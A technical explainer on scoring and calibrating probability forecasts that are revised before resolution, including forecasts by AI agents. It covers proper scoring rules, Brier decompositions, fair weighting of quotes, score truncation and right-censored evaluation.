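# Scoring the calibration of AI forecasts that are revised before the event resolves

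## Revised forecasts, scoring rules and calibration

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that a parliament passes its budget before July. Over many such forecasts, anyone can check whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Meteorologists developed much of the method, and most of the standard theory assumes one forecast per event. But many forecasters revise their probabilities as they read the news, sometimes dozens of times, before anyone knows the outcome. AI agents, meaning language models that search for evidence and use tools over many steps, now produce revised forecasts too.

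In an invented example, an agent forecasts whether a port strike will end by 10 June. It starts at 40% when the question opens on 1 June, moves to 55% on the morning of 4 June, drops to 30% on 6 June and jumps to 90% on 10 June. The strike ends that evening. It is not obvious which of the four forecasts to judge against the outcome. The 90% forecast looks good, but the agent made it on the last day. On four of the ten days, anyone consulting the agent would have found the 30% forecast, which looks bad.

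Each of those numbers is a *quote*, which is one probability issued by a forecaster for one question at one time. A quote holds until the next one replaces it, so the agent's *standing quote* on 8 June is 30% even though it issued nothing that day. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the same convention (*Scores FAQ*). The change from one quote to the next is a *revision*, and the sequence of quotes in time order is the *path*. *Resolution* is the moment that settles the outcome. The *scheduled close* is the date, set when the question opens, after which the organisers take no more quotes. In the example, the two fall on the same day. If the strike had ended on 5 June, the question would have resolved five days before its scheduled close, and the agent would never have issued its last two quotes.

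Forecast paths arise in several ways. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed about three months of news to AI agents, day by day, and let them choose when to revise their forecasts on 330 questions. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, had an agent return to the same open question at several checkpoints and represented its path as a list of time-prediction pairs. A path can also fit within a single research session, during which the agent in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) records its current probability several times.

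### Scoring a single quote

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the quote and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 55% quote on the strike scores (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025. Lower is better, and a quote of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score as the sum of the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so that version runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the one used here. Both versions are still in use, so published figures may not be directly comparable.

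The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The 90% quote scores ln 0.9 = −0.105. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. Metaculus uses this sign, but many statisticians flip it so that lower is better, as with the Brier score.

| Quote issued | Quote | Days standing | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 40% | 3 | 0.36 | −0.92 |
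| 4 June | 55% | 2 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 6 June | 30% | 4 | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 10 June | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | −0.11 |

The log score and the Brier score differ most for extreme forecasts. Metaculus gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%. If the event happens, the log score improves by 0.009. If it doesn't, the log score worsens by 2.3, from −4.6 to −6.9. A forecast of 100% would have scored minus infinity in that case, whereas the Brier score is never worse than 1. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Metaculus builds its scores on the log score and the site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

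Both are *proper scoring rules*: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. For the Brier score this takes two lines to show. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is q and quotes p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

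The quote p affects the expected score only through (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. Any other quote worsens the expected score, so the rule is *strictly* proper. The log score is also strictly proper, since its expected value, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), peaks at p = q.

Many scoring rules that look sensible reward forecasters for misreporting what they believe. One such rule scores a forecast by the probability it put on what happened, so 80% on an event that occurs scores 0.8. Metaculus tries this rule on the question of whether a fair die will show a six. The honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while 5% scores 0.80 and 0% would score higher still.

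### Calibration

A score applies to a single quote, whereas *calibration* is the agreement, across a collection of quotes, between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Nobody can tell whether a single quote of 30% was calibrated because, as Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) point out in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, there is only one observation to compare it with. With a hundred quotes of 30%, each on a different question, one can check whether about 30 of the events happened.

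A *calibration curve*, also called a reliability diagram, plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Brier published the numbers for an early curve, based on 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast was below 20%, rain fell 7% of the time. The frequencies in the next three groups were 10%, 29% and 40%, and when the forecast was 80% or more, rain fell only half the time. Rain was more frequent when the forecasts were higher, but Brier noted that the forecasters' scale needed adjusting.

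*Expected calibration error* boils the curve down to one number. The usual recipe sorts the quotes into groups of similar value, finds the gap between average quote and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all quotes in the group) × |observed frequency − average quote|.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of language models on prediction-market questions, uses this formula with ten groups. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) object that curves built by grouping can change with arbitrary choices about the groups, and they propose a method that picks the groups automatically. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel inside a group. If a forecaster's 62% forecasts come true 68% of the time and an equal number of 68% forecasts come true 62% of the time, the formula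 gives zero error for a group running from 60% to 70%.

### Splitting the Brier score

Calibration is only one part of accuracy. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

*Uncertainty* depends only on the events. If a fraction b of them happened, it equals b(1 − b), the score of someone who quotes b every time. *Miscalibration* is the average squared gap between each quote and the frequency with which events given that quote happened. *Discrimination* is the average squared gap between those frequencies and b. It is large when events with high quotes happened more often than events with low ones. Murphy called miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". The names used here come from *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting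 tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) and avoid confusion with the resolution of a question.

Suppose a forecaster answers 20 questions once each. It gives a probability of 80% for ten of the events, and six of those happen. It gives 20% for the other ten, and two happen. In total, 8 of the 20 events happen, so b = 0.4.

- Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
- Miscalibration is ½(0.8 − 0.6)² + ½(0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02.
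- Discrimination is ½(0.6 − 0.4)² + ½(0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04.

The split gives 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.22, and averaging the twenty Brier scores directly gives the same. (The expected calibration error, which uses plain gaps where Murphy squares them, is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.)

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to read the parts. An analyst first replaces each forecast in the record with how often the event happened when that forecast was given, so that each 80% becomes 60%. This lowers the average score from 0.22 to 0.20, and the difference of 0.02 is the miscalibration. A forecaster who says 40% every time scores 0.24, and the difference of 0.04 between that score and the corrected one is the discrimination. The parts add up exactly to the average score only when the forecaster uses a small set of distinct values. If the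 analyst has to group forecasts such as 61%, 63% and 68%, the three parts generally leave a small remainder.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster quotes 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another quotes 50% every day. Over an even number of days both have zero miscalibration, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, and the difference is entirely due to discrimination. A third forecaster, who quotes 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days, is miscalibrated but scores 0.0625, far better than the forecaster who always quotes 50%. Foster and Hart also recall a 1998 theorem by Foster and Rakesh Vohra, which shows that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can guarantee long-run calibration by following a randomised procedure, whatever the weather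 does. They conclude that the Brier score is the better test of expertise. This is a good reason to read calibration figures alongside a proper score.

### What repeated quotes change

So far we have assumed one forecast per question. Wilkinson and Ferro call this a rolling-event sequence, in which each forecast has its own event and the forecaster learns the result before making the next forecast. In a fixed-event sequence, every forecast concerns the same event. They note that fixed-event sequences are common in many fields and that statisticians have said very little about their calibration. Our earlier assumptions fail in several ways for these sequences.

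The standard estimate of expected calibration error, set out in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), requires an independent sample, but the quotes on a path all share one outcome. If an agent issues thirty quotes between 60% and 70% on a single question, its calibration curve has thirty entries in that group, but their observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%. The thirty entries carry about as much information on calibration as one would.

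Forecasting also tends to get easier as the *lead time*, the time between a quote and the close or resolution of its question, shrinks. Goel and colleagues tested how much daily news helped one model, GPT 5.5. By the last day of the simulation, its top answer was correct on 24.8% of questions when news arrived daily and on 17.9% when no new articles were added. Chai and colleagues found that forecasts generally improved from the first stated probability to the last even within single research sessions. An average over a path therefore mixes hard forecasts with easy ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, caution that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Two agents can answer the same questions and still fail that condition if one quotes early and the other late.

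The number of quotes also varies by model and by question. In FutureSim, DeepSeek V4 Pro revised its forecast on almost every question, GLM 5.1 made the fewest updates of the models tested, and Qwen3.6 Plus gave a forecast on only 36.7% of the questions. Merkle and Hartman used data from a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, where competitors had to give a forecast every day. Some questions closed within a week and others stayed open for months. At one quote a day, a six-month question supplies about 180 quotes and a one-week question supplies 7. Murphy's split weights every quote equally, so the long question would count about 25 times as much. Merkle and Hartman derived a weighted split to deal with this.

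Last, many questions stop when the event occurs, so the outcome helps to determine how many quotes there are. One question in that tournament was whether China and North Korea would have a substantial military conflict during 2014, with daily forecasts due until a conflict broke out or the year ended. Two questions of this type might each be scheduled to run for 100 days, with one quote a day. If the event happens on day 10 in one and never happens in the other, the record holds 10 quotes with the outcome "yes" and 100 with the outcome "no". The event then appears to have happened 9% of the time when counted by quotes, although it happened in half of the questions. The possibility of an early ending can also give forecasters an incentive to misreport their probabilities, depending on how the organisers score the remaining days.

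Analysts have several ways of turning a path into a verdict, and the strike record shows how far apart they can land:

- A *time-weighted score* counts each quote in proportion to how long it stood, which gives the agent a Brier score of 0.35.
- A *final-quote score* counts only the last quote before close or resolution, here the 90%, for a score of 0.01.
- A *fixed-date score*, which Metaculus calls a spot score, counts only the quote standing at a moment set in advance; if that moment were noon on 5 June, the score would be 0.20.
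- *All-quote pooling* treats every quote on every question as a separate forecast of equal weight, so the strike adds four entries to the pool, with an average score of 0.27.
- Tests of the revisions look at the movements of the path, and ask whether it behaves like a *martingale*, a sequence whose next value is on average equal to its present value given everything in it so far.

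## Which weightings are fair to an honest forecaster

Each of those scores weights the quotes on a path differently. Some weightings make an honest and well-informed agent look miscalibrated, and some reward it for reporting numbers it doesn't believe. Both problems tend to arise when the weight of a quote depends on what happens after the agent makes it. The remedy is a *weight known in advance*, which depends only on what the agent knew when it made the quote.

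### Deriving the rule

Take one question and divide the time from its opening to its scheduled close into moments 1 to n, such as days. Let Y be the outcome, 1 or 0. Let p_t be the agent's standing quote at moment t and w_t the weight that an analyst gives to it. If the question resolves early, the remaining weights are zero. The analyst adds up the weighted gaps between outcome and quote:

w₁(Y − p₁) + w₂(Y − p₂) + … + wₙ(Y − pₙ).

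Over many questions, a positive total means the events happened more often than the quotes implied, and a negative total means less often. The agent is honest if p_t always equals the chance of the event given everything it knows at moment t. An honest agent's expected total should be zero, and four steps show when it is.

1. Fix a moment t and what the agent knows at that moment. Given that knowledge, the expected value of Y is the chance of the event, which equals p_t by assumption. The expected value of Y − p_t is therefore zero.
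2. If the agent's knowledge at t already settles the weight w_t, the weight acts as a constant. The expected value of w_t(Y − p_t) is w_t times zero, which is zero.
3. The first two steps hold whatever the agent happens to know at t, so the expected value is still zero after averaging over everything it might have known.
4. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Adding up the moments, and then the questions, gives zero again.

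The derivation doesn't require the quotes to be independent. The shared outcome makes a real record stray further from zero, but the expected value stays where it is. Early endings do no harm by themselves either, because the agent knows at moment t whether the question is still open. The weight can even depend on the quote. An analyst who gives a weight of one to quotes between 60% and 70% and zero to the rest is computing one point of a calibration curve, and the derivation covers that case. (If the score also determines a reward, the agent must not be able to influence the weights. Otherwise it could shift weight towards the questions it finds easy.)

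Step 2 fails when the weight depends on later events. The expected value of w_t(Y − p_t) is then the covariance between the weight w_t and the gap Y − p_t. This covariance can still be zero. For example, an analyst who rolls a die after the close to decide which quote counts treats the agent fairly. The weighting is unfair when a quote tends to get more weight if the event happens than if it doesn't, or the reverse.

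### A two-day example

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some event will occur by the end of day 2. Each event has a 20% chance of occurring on day 1 and, if it does not, a 25% chance of occurring on day 2. The chance at the start is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%, so an honest forecaster quotes 40% on day 1, and 25% on day 2 if the question is still open. If the events occur at exactly the expected rates, 20 questions resolve "yes" on day 1, 20 more on day 2, and 60 resolve "no".

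The table shows how much weight the day-1 quote gets under three methods: counting every open day once, averaging over each question's open days so that all questions have equal weight, and scoring only the final quote.

| | Questions | Counting every open day | Averaging over open days | Scoring the final quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight if the event occurs on day 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight if the event occurs on day 2 | 20 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
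| Weight if the event never occurs | 60 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Total weight of day-1 quotes | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Part of it on events that occurred | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| How often the 40% quote comes true | | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Best day-1 report | | 40% | 50% | 100% |

The agent's quotes are correct and identical in every column. Averaging over open days makes the 40% quote look ten points too low, because a day-1 quote counts double if the event happens that day and closes the question. Scoring only the final quote is worse, because a day-1 quote then counts only if the event happens that day, so every day-1 quote that counts comes true. The 25% quotes on day 2 come true 25% of the time under all three methods, since by then the agent knows how much they will count.

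Counting every open day is fair even though long questions supply more quotes. In the previous section's example, the event occurred in 50% of the questions, but those questions supplied only 9% of the quotes. The 9% figure is valid, but it has to be compared with the average quote over the same open days. In the two-day example, the honest quotes average 33% over the 180 open days, and 33% of those days belong to questions in which the event occurred, although it occurred in 40% of the questions.

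The derivation also assumes that the agent still believes a quote it leaves standing. Suppose the agent quotes 40% on day 1 and never revisits it. The quote then stands on all 180 open days and comes true on 33% of them. The weights are fair here, and the quote looks too high because it was too high on day 2, when the chance had fallen to 25%.

The best reports in the last row follow from a short calculation. Let q be the agent's true belief, a the average weight the quote will get if the event happens, and b the average weight if it does not. The expected weighted Brier score of a report p is

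qa(1 − p)² + (1 − q)bp²,

which is lowest at

p = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

If a equals b, the best report is the agent's honest probability, q. If not, the agent should multiply its honest odds by a/b. The same holds for the log score. When the analyst averages over open days, a is 0.75 and b is 0.5, so an agent with honest odds of 2 to 3 should report even odds, or 50%. Doing so improves its expected score per question from 0.231 to 0.225 (lower is better). Under final-quote scoring, reporting 100% on day 1 improves it from 0.222 to 0.150.

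The distortion can be far greater than ten points. Some tournaments average scores over the days a question is open, and *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) gives a case in which a forecaster who believes 10% does best by reporting 74%. Dividing a pooled score by the total number of open days also creates a small distortion, because the outcomes affect that total. With 100 two-day questions, it moves the best report only from 40% to about 40.1%.

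Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, arrive at a similar formula by considering impatience. In their example, Alice leads Bob 1–0 in a best-of-three series, and a forecaster states the probability that Alice will win it. Alice could win the series in the next match but could lose it only in the one after. A forecaster who values a reward after the next match 1 + r times as much as a later one should report

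(q + er) / (1 + er),

where e is the chance of an early win. Averaging over open days in the two-day example has the same effect as an r of 1, since it doubles the weight of an early ending. With q = 0.4 and e = 0.2, the formula gives 0.6/1.2, the same 50% as in the table.

Hoga and Lehmann compare this to the "forecaster's dilemma", in which the public looks back at forecasts only after a disaster, so people who always predict disaster seem the most accurate. Philosophers have debated a related problem. According to Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, Levinstein claims that no strictly proper score in a broad class can let the importance of accuracy differ from one possible world to another. Janda argues that a theory of rational belief based on accuracy can still allow for such differences.

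### Score truncation

Metaculus avoids the problem by dividing the sum of the daily scores by the question's scheduled length. If a question resolves early, each remaining day until the scheduled close scores zero and still counts in the average. The site calls this *score truncation*. Its example is a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only in 2030. Without truncation, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100%, when only a "yes" can end the question, and lowering the forecast later.

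In the two-day example, the day-1 quote now has a weight of ½ in all 100 questions, whatever happens next. The honest agent's expected score is 0.195. Reporting 50% on day 1 raises it to 0.200, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.375, so the agent again does best by reporting honestly.

Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same correction and sketch a proof. They treat each short period as a separate question with its own Brier score and a fixed weight equal to the period's length divided by the question's scheduled length. Honest reporting gives the best expected score for each period and therefore for their sum. They describe the correction as *not* truncating the participation rate, so "truncating" has opposite meanings in the two places. Metaculus made a related change in an earlier overhaul, when it switched to rewarding forecasters for being right for as long as possible. Its *New scoring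 system* mentions that the switch also fixed a concern about early resolutions.

A score of zero means different things under different scoring rules. Under the Brier score, zero is perfect, and an agent would get it by quoting 100% once the event had happened. Metaculus's baseline score is a rescaled log score, 100 × log₂(2p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. It gives +100 for certainty in the right answer and 0 for a quote of 50%, so zero here means no better than chance.

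Suppose the port strike had ended on 5 June, after three days with forecasts of 40% and two with forecasts of 55%. The table compares the average over the five open days with the truncated average over all ten scheduled days.

| Score | Average over 5 open days | Truncated average over 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Baseline score (higher is better) | −14 | −7 |

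The truncated Brier score looks good only because half the days count as perfect. The baseline score has moved halfway towards chance. The same arithmetic shrinks a positive baseline score for an agent with a good record, and users complain to Metaculus about getting a small score when they were right.

Scoring each day after resolution as zero doesn't affect the incentive to be honest, whether zero represents a perfect forecast or a 50% forecast, because the agent can't change those scores. It also doesn't affect comparisons between agents that answer the same questions over the same period, since they get the same zeros. But a truncated Brier average makes an agent look better if its questions happen to resolve early, because zero is the best possible Brier score. Subtracting 0.25 from each open day's Brier score removes that advantage by making zero equivalent to a 50% forecast, as in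 the baseline score.

The days before an agent's first forecast need more careful scoring because the agent decides when to start. Metaculus also gives those days a zero, which encourages anyone who expects to beat chance to start early. Giving missing days a raw Brier score of zero would discourage starting early, because zero is a perfect Brier score and an agent could get it by never forecasting.

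### Impatient forecasters

Truncation fixes the weights in the formula, but forecasters may still value some points more than others. Sempere and Lawsen report a comment by a top 1% forecaster on the platform CSET-Foretell, on a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. The forecaster expected to earn a lot of points if the answer was "yes", but said a "no" would probably take five years, by which time they would no longer care about their predictions on the site.

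Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in Metaculus data from August 2024. They sorted questions by hand into 775 with a fixed verification date, such as elections, and 798 in which the event could happen early but could not be ruled out early. Metaculus awards points soon after a question resolves, so only in the second group can a forecaster earn points early by correctly predicting "yes". Among forecasts of 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time in the fixed-date group and 17.1% of the time in the other. The gap remained when they compared each of 202 forecasters' results across the two groups and balanced the topics. In that analysis, events in the second group that happened 70% of the time had an average forecast of about 79%.

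The gap seems real. The result hardly changed when Hoga and Lehmann kept only one forecast per person per question, either the first or the last. Keeping only the last forecast should make early events look *under*-forecast, as in the final column of the two-day table, so that kind of weighting error can't explain the finding.

It is less clear whether impatience is the cause. Hoga and Lehmann argue that an ordinary bias would not reverse when a question asks whether an event will *fail* to happen. In a small set of such questions, the bias did reverse, and the forecasts were too low. But forecasters who overestimate how often things change would also put too little probability on nothing happening, which would produce the same pattern.

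Their preferred remedy is to replace open-ended questions with fixed-date ones and withhold all rewards until that date. They acknowledge that this loses some information about timing and does nothing about informal rewards, such as the reputation gained by being right early.

### Scoring only the questions that have resolved so far

An analyst who wants results in March may score only the questions that have resolved by then. This gives each quote a weight of one if its question has resolved and zero otherwise, so the weight depends on events after the quote.

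Suppose an agent makes an honest forecast of 40% on each of 100 year-long questions. The event occurs in 10 of them in each quarter and never occurs in the other 60. By the end of March, 10 questions have resolved, and by the end of September, 30 have, all "yes". The other 60 resolve "no" only in December, which brings the frequency of "yes" down to 40%.

The bias is easier to miss in a mixed set of questions. Suppose the set also includes 100 short questions that close at the end of March, again with honest forecasts of 40%. By then, 40 of the short questions and 10 of the long ones have resolved "yes", out of 110 resolved questions. The 40% forecasts have come true 45% of the time, which makes the agent look mildly underconfident.

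Hoga and Lehmann call this a "surprisingly early bias", and they avoided it by using only questions that had to resolve by the time they collected their data. They also warn against grouping forecasts by how long the event took to happen. Events with short waits mostly came sooner than expected, so even perfectly calibrated forecasts will look too low for them.

Selecting questions by resolution also gives away answers in *backtests*, which ask a language model to forecast events that have already happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026. If a 2025 test includes the question because it has resolved, the answer must be "no", and a model that knows the date of the test can work this out without forecasting.

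Paleka and colleagues found the problem in two existing datasets. One contained questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early in this way. The other required resolution by August 2024, and at least 10% of its questions were trivial to answer for the same reason.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only the questions for which *every* possible answer could be checked by the evaluation date. A scheduled close before that date is usually enough. Since the close is fixed when the question opens, this selection is a weight known in advance. It also prevents a question's inclusion from hinting at its answer, though misdated search results can still leak answers. The resulting dataset is smaller and has few long-range questions, and they note that suitable questions are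 already scarce.

### Counting back from the resolution

Analysts often want to compare forecasts made the same length of time before each question resolved, such as one week. But nobody knew at the time that the question would resolve in a week.

In the two-day example, an analyst might score the quote that stood one day before the day of resolution. The 20 questions that ended on day 1 have no such quote, so they drop out. The other 80 were quoted at 40% on day 1, and 20 of them (25%) come true. If the analyst instead scores the final quote, zero days back, the 40% quotes come true 100% of the time. An honest forecast can therefore look much too high or much too low, depending on how far back the analyst counts.

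Counting back can also make an agent seem to know more than it does. For example, 1,000 questions might each ask whether an event will happen during the year, with a 10% chance every month until it does. An agent that knows only this rate and the date forecasts 72% at the start of January, 47% at the start of July and 10% at the start of December. The analyst takes the forecast from the start of the month in which each question ended.

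About 282 of the 1,000 events never happen. Those questions all end in December, so each has a quote of 10%. The other 718 or so events happen, all but 31 of them before December, with quotes of 19% or more. In the analyst's data, every event with a quote above 10% happens. The agent therefore appears to separate events from non-events almost perfectly, although it treated all the questions alike.

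Choosing the scoring time by counting from the opening or the scheduled close avoids this problem. At the start of December, about 314 questions are still open, all with a quote of 10%, and the event happens in about 31 of them. Questions that ended earlier have no quote at that time, but leaving them out is fair because the agent already knew they were over.

### Scoring events that have not happened yet

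Waiting for every question to reach its scheduled close can take years. A partial alternative is to give a provisional score to every open question, including those where the event has not happened yet. Statisticians call such observations *right-censored*, because the analyst knows only that the event, if it ever happens, will happen after the evaluation date. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) sets out how to score forecasts in such cases.

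The agent has to say when the event might happen as well as whether it will. Suppose that on 1 January it gives a 10% chance that the event will have happened by the end of March, 20% by the end of June, 30% by the end of September and 40% by the end of December. On 30 June, an analyst can score the first two figures:

- If nothing has happened, their Brier scores are 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.2² = 0.04, with an average of 0.025.
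- If the event happened in May, the scores are 0.1² = 0.01 and (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, with an average of 0.325.

Each figure answers a separate fixed-date question, and by 30 June the answer to both is available whether or not the event has occurred. The weights are known in advance, so an honest agent has no reason to shade its figures. Taggart and colleagues apply the same idea to every moment up to the evaluation date instead of a few chosen ones. If F(s) is the stated probability that the event will have happened by time s, their score adds up the squared error of F(s) from the start to the evaluation date τ:

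∫₀^τ (1{event has happened by s} − F(s))² ds,

where the term in curly brackets stands for 1 if the event has happened by s and 0 if it has not. This is a threshold-weighted version of the *continuous ranked probability score*, which extends the Brier score to forecasts of a quantity such as a waiting time.

They tested several methods on 10,000 simulated product failures, using forecasters whose true ranking they partly knew. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. The table shows the scores for the forecaster who was best by design and for one who had the same information but expected failures too early. Lower scores are better.

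| Method | Best forecaster | Forecaster who expects failures too early |
|---|---|---|
| Only failures in the first 4 months | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| All products, provisional score at 6 months | 0.232 | 0.275 |
| All products, provisional score at 12 months | 0.479 | 0.558 |

Scoring only the products that had already failed ranked the wrong forecaster higher, and the provisional score corrected this. Taggart and colleagues also tried survival-CRPS, an existing method that includes the surviving products, but it still got the order wrong. It scores forecasts for dates after τ if the event has happened and ignores those dates if it has not. In the June example, it would score the September and December figures only if the event had already occurred, so the agent would gain by inflating them.

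For some kinds of event, most of the data would be unusable without provisional scoring. Taggart and colleagues applied it to seven-day river forecasts issued at 665 different times. More than 81% of the time, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within seven days.

The method requires the analyst to set a common evaluation horizon for all the forecasts beforehand, and the agent to have stated probabilities for dates up to that horizon. An agent that said only "40% by the end of December" gave no probability for June. The analyst could derive one by assuming a constant monthly chance, but the score would then depend on that assumption as well as on the agent's forecast.

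A provisional score covers only the period up to the horizon, and the ranking of imperfect forecasters can change as the horizon moves. In the simulation, a forecaster who had good information but expected failures too late scored 0.380 at six months, while one with less information and no such bias scored 0.440. At twelve months the order reversed, with the first forecaster scoring 0.943 and the second 0.920. The method also can't score forecasts of the *average* waiting time, because two forecasts can agree up to the horizon and have different averages. Medians and other percentiles don't have this problem.

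Sometimes observation ends at a different and unpredictable time for each question, for example because an organiser withdraws some of them. Jonkers and Van Wallendael (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, extend the approach to such cases. Their score remains proper if when observation ends is independent of when the event occurs, given the background information on each case. An organiser who withdraws questions about a leader's departure whenever the leader falls ill would violate this condition. They also found that some existing scores, whose weights depend on the forecast itself, can reverse the ranking of forecasters.

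A more drastic option is to score forecasts immediately against a proxy for the outcome. Witkowski's *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* develops this method and tests it on data from a large geopolitical tournament, where it was competitive with ordinary proper scores when there were few questions. The method requires a suitable proxy, whereas provisional scoring uses only what has happened by the evaluation date.

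## Time-weighted scoring

A time-weighted score measures how good the agent's forecasts were over the period in which someone might have relied on them. The analyst carries each quote forward until the agent replaces it, scores the current quote each day, averages the daily scores within each question, and then averages across questions. The result is the expected score for a reader who picks a question at random and looks up the forecast on a random day. In the strike example, that reader has a 40% chance of finding the 30% quote and a 10% chance of finding the 90% quote.

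### The calculation

The US intelligence tournament mentioned earlier was called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), and it scored its competitors in this way. In the notation of Merkle and Hartman, slightly adapted, a question j that stays open for nⱼ days has a *mean daily error* of

MDEⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ Σₘ (pᵢⱼₘ − yⱼₘ)².

Here pᵢⱼₘ is the probability given on day i to answer m, and yⱼₘ is 1 if that answer proved right and 0 if not. Adding up the errors over all the answers puts the score on Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2. The overall score is the mean of the mean daily errors over all J questions:

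MMDE = (1/J) Σⱼ MDEⱼ.

Every question counts equally, so one day's forecast has a weight of 1/(J × nⱼ). This stops long questions from dominating, but a day on a one-week question then counts about 26 times as much as a day on a six-month one. (For questions that can end early, it is safer to divide by the scheduled length.)

Metaculus weights each forecast by the exact time it stands instead of counting days, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts 1/24 as much as one that stands for a day. Its worked example is a question that stays open for five days and resolves "yes". The example uses baseline scores, so higher is better.

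| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New quote | none | 40% | 70% | none | 80% |
| Standing quote | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 |

The average is +27, with day 1 counting as zero. Averaging over only the four days with a standing quote would have given +33.

Goel and colleagues apply the method to AI agents in FutureSim. Their daily score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for no forecast, and negative for a sufficiently bad one. They average the daily scores over the days each question is open, add up the averages for all questions, and multiply by 100. All 330 questions opened on the same day, and the agents could see when each would resolve, so they knew the weights in advance.

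How an analyst treats the days before a person's first forecast can change the results a lot. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) describes two people who forecast an event that happens on day 3. One gives 75% on days 1 and 2, and the other waits and gives 75% on day 2 only. If the analyst ignores days without a forecast, both get the same score, although the second person had an extra day of news before forecasting.

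How a score treats the days before a forecaster's first quote can change a study's findings. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 414,168 scores of 9,694 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which took part in ACE. They regressed different scores on one another, which gives coefficients that behave much like correlations. A score that ignored the missing days had coefficients of only 0.63 to 0.69 with scores that filled them in. Those had coefficients of 0.94 to 1.00 with one another, whether they filled the days with the other forecasters' average score or the score for even odds. Training in probability and working in teams were associated with better results only on the score that ignored the missing days.

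### A calibration measure with the same weights

Merkle and Hartman's weighted version of Murphy's split allows any set of weights that sum to 1, so its parts can add up to a time-weighted score. For yes/no questions, the analyst first groups the standing quotes by value. Let W_k be the total weight of group k, p_k its quote, and o_k the weighted frequency with which its events happened. If b is the weighted frequency over all groups, then

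weighted Brier score = b(1 − b) + Σ W_k(p_k − o_k)² − Σ W_k(o_k − b)².

The three terms are again uncertainty, miscalibration and discrimination. The proof has two steps.

1. Within group k, the average squared error is (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). The first part is the cost of quoting p_k instead of o_k. The second is the error that would remain after correcting the quote.
2. Since b is the weighted average of the o_k, the remaining errors add up to b(1 − b) − Σ W_k(o_k − b)². Adding the first parts gives the formula.

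With these weights, the point at 70% on the calibration curve, for example, shows what fraction of the time the agent spent at 70% was on events that went on to happen.

### Quotes left standing too long

This kind of calibration curve can reveal an agent that neglects its forecasts, such as the one in the two-day example that quotes 40% once and never revises it. If each of its 100 quotes counts once, the agent is perfectly calibrated, because 40 of the events happen. But if each quote counts once for every day it stands, events that happen make up only 33% of the total.

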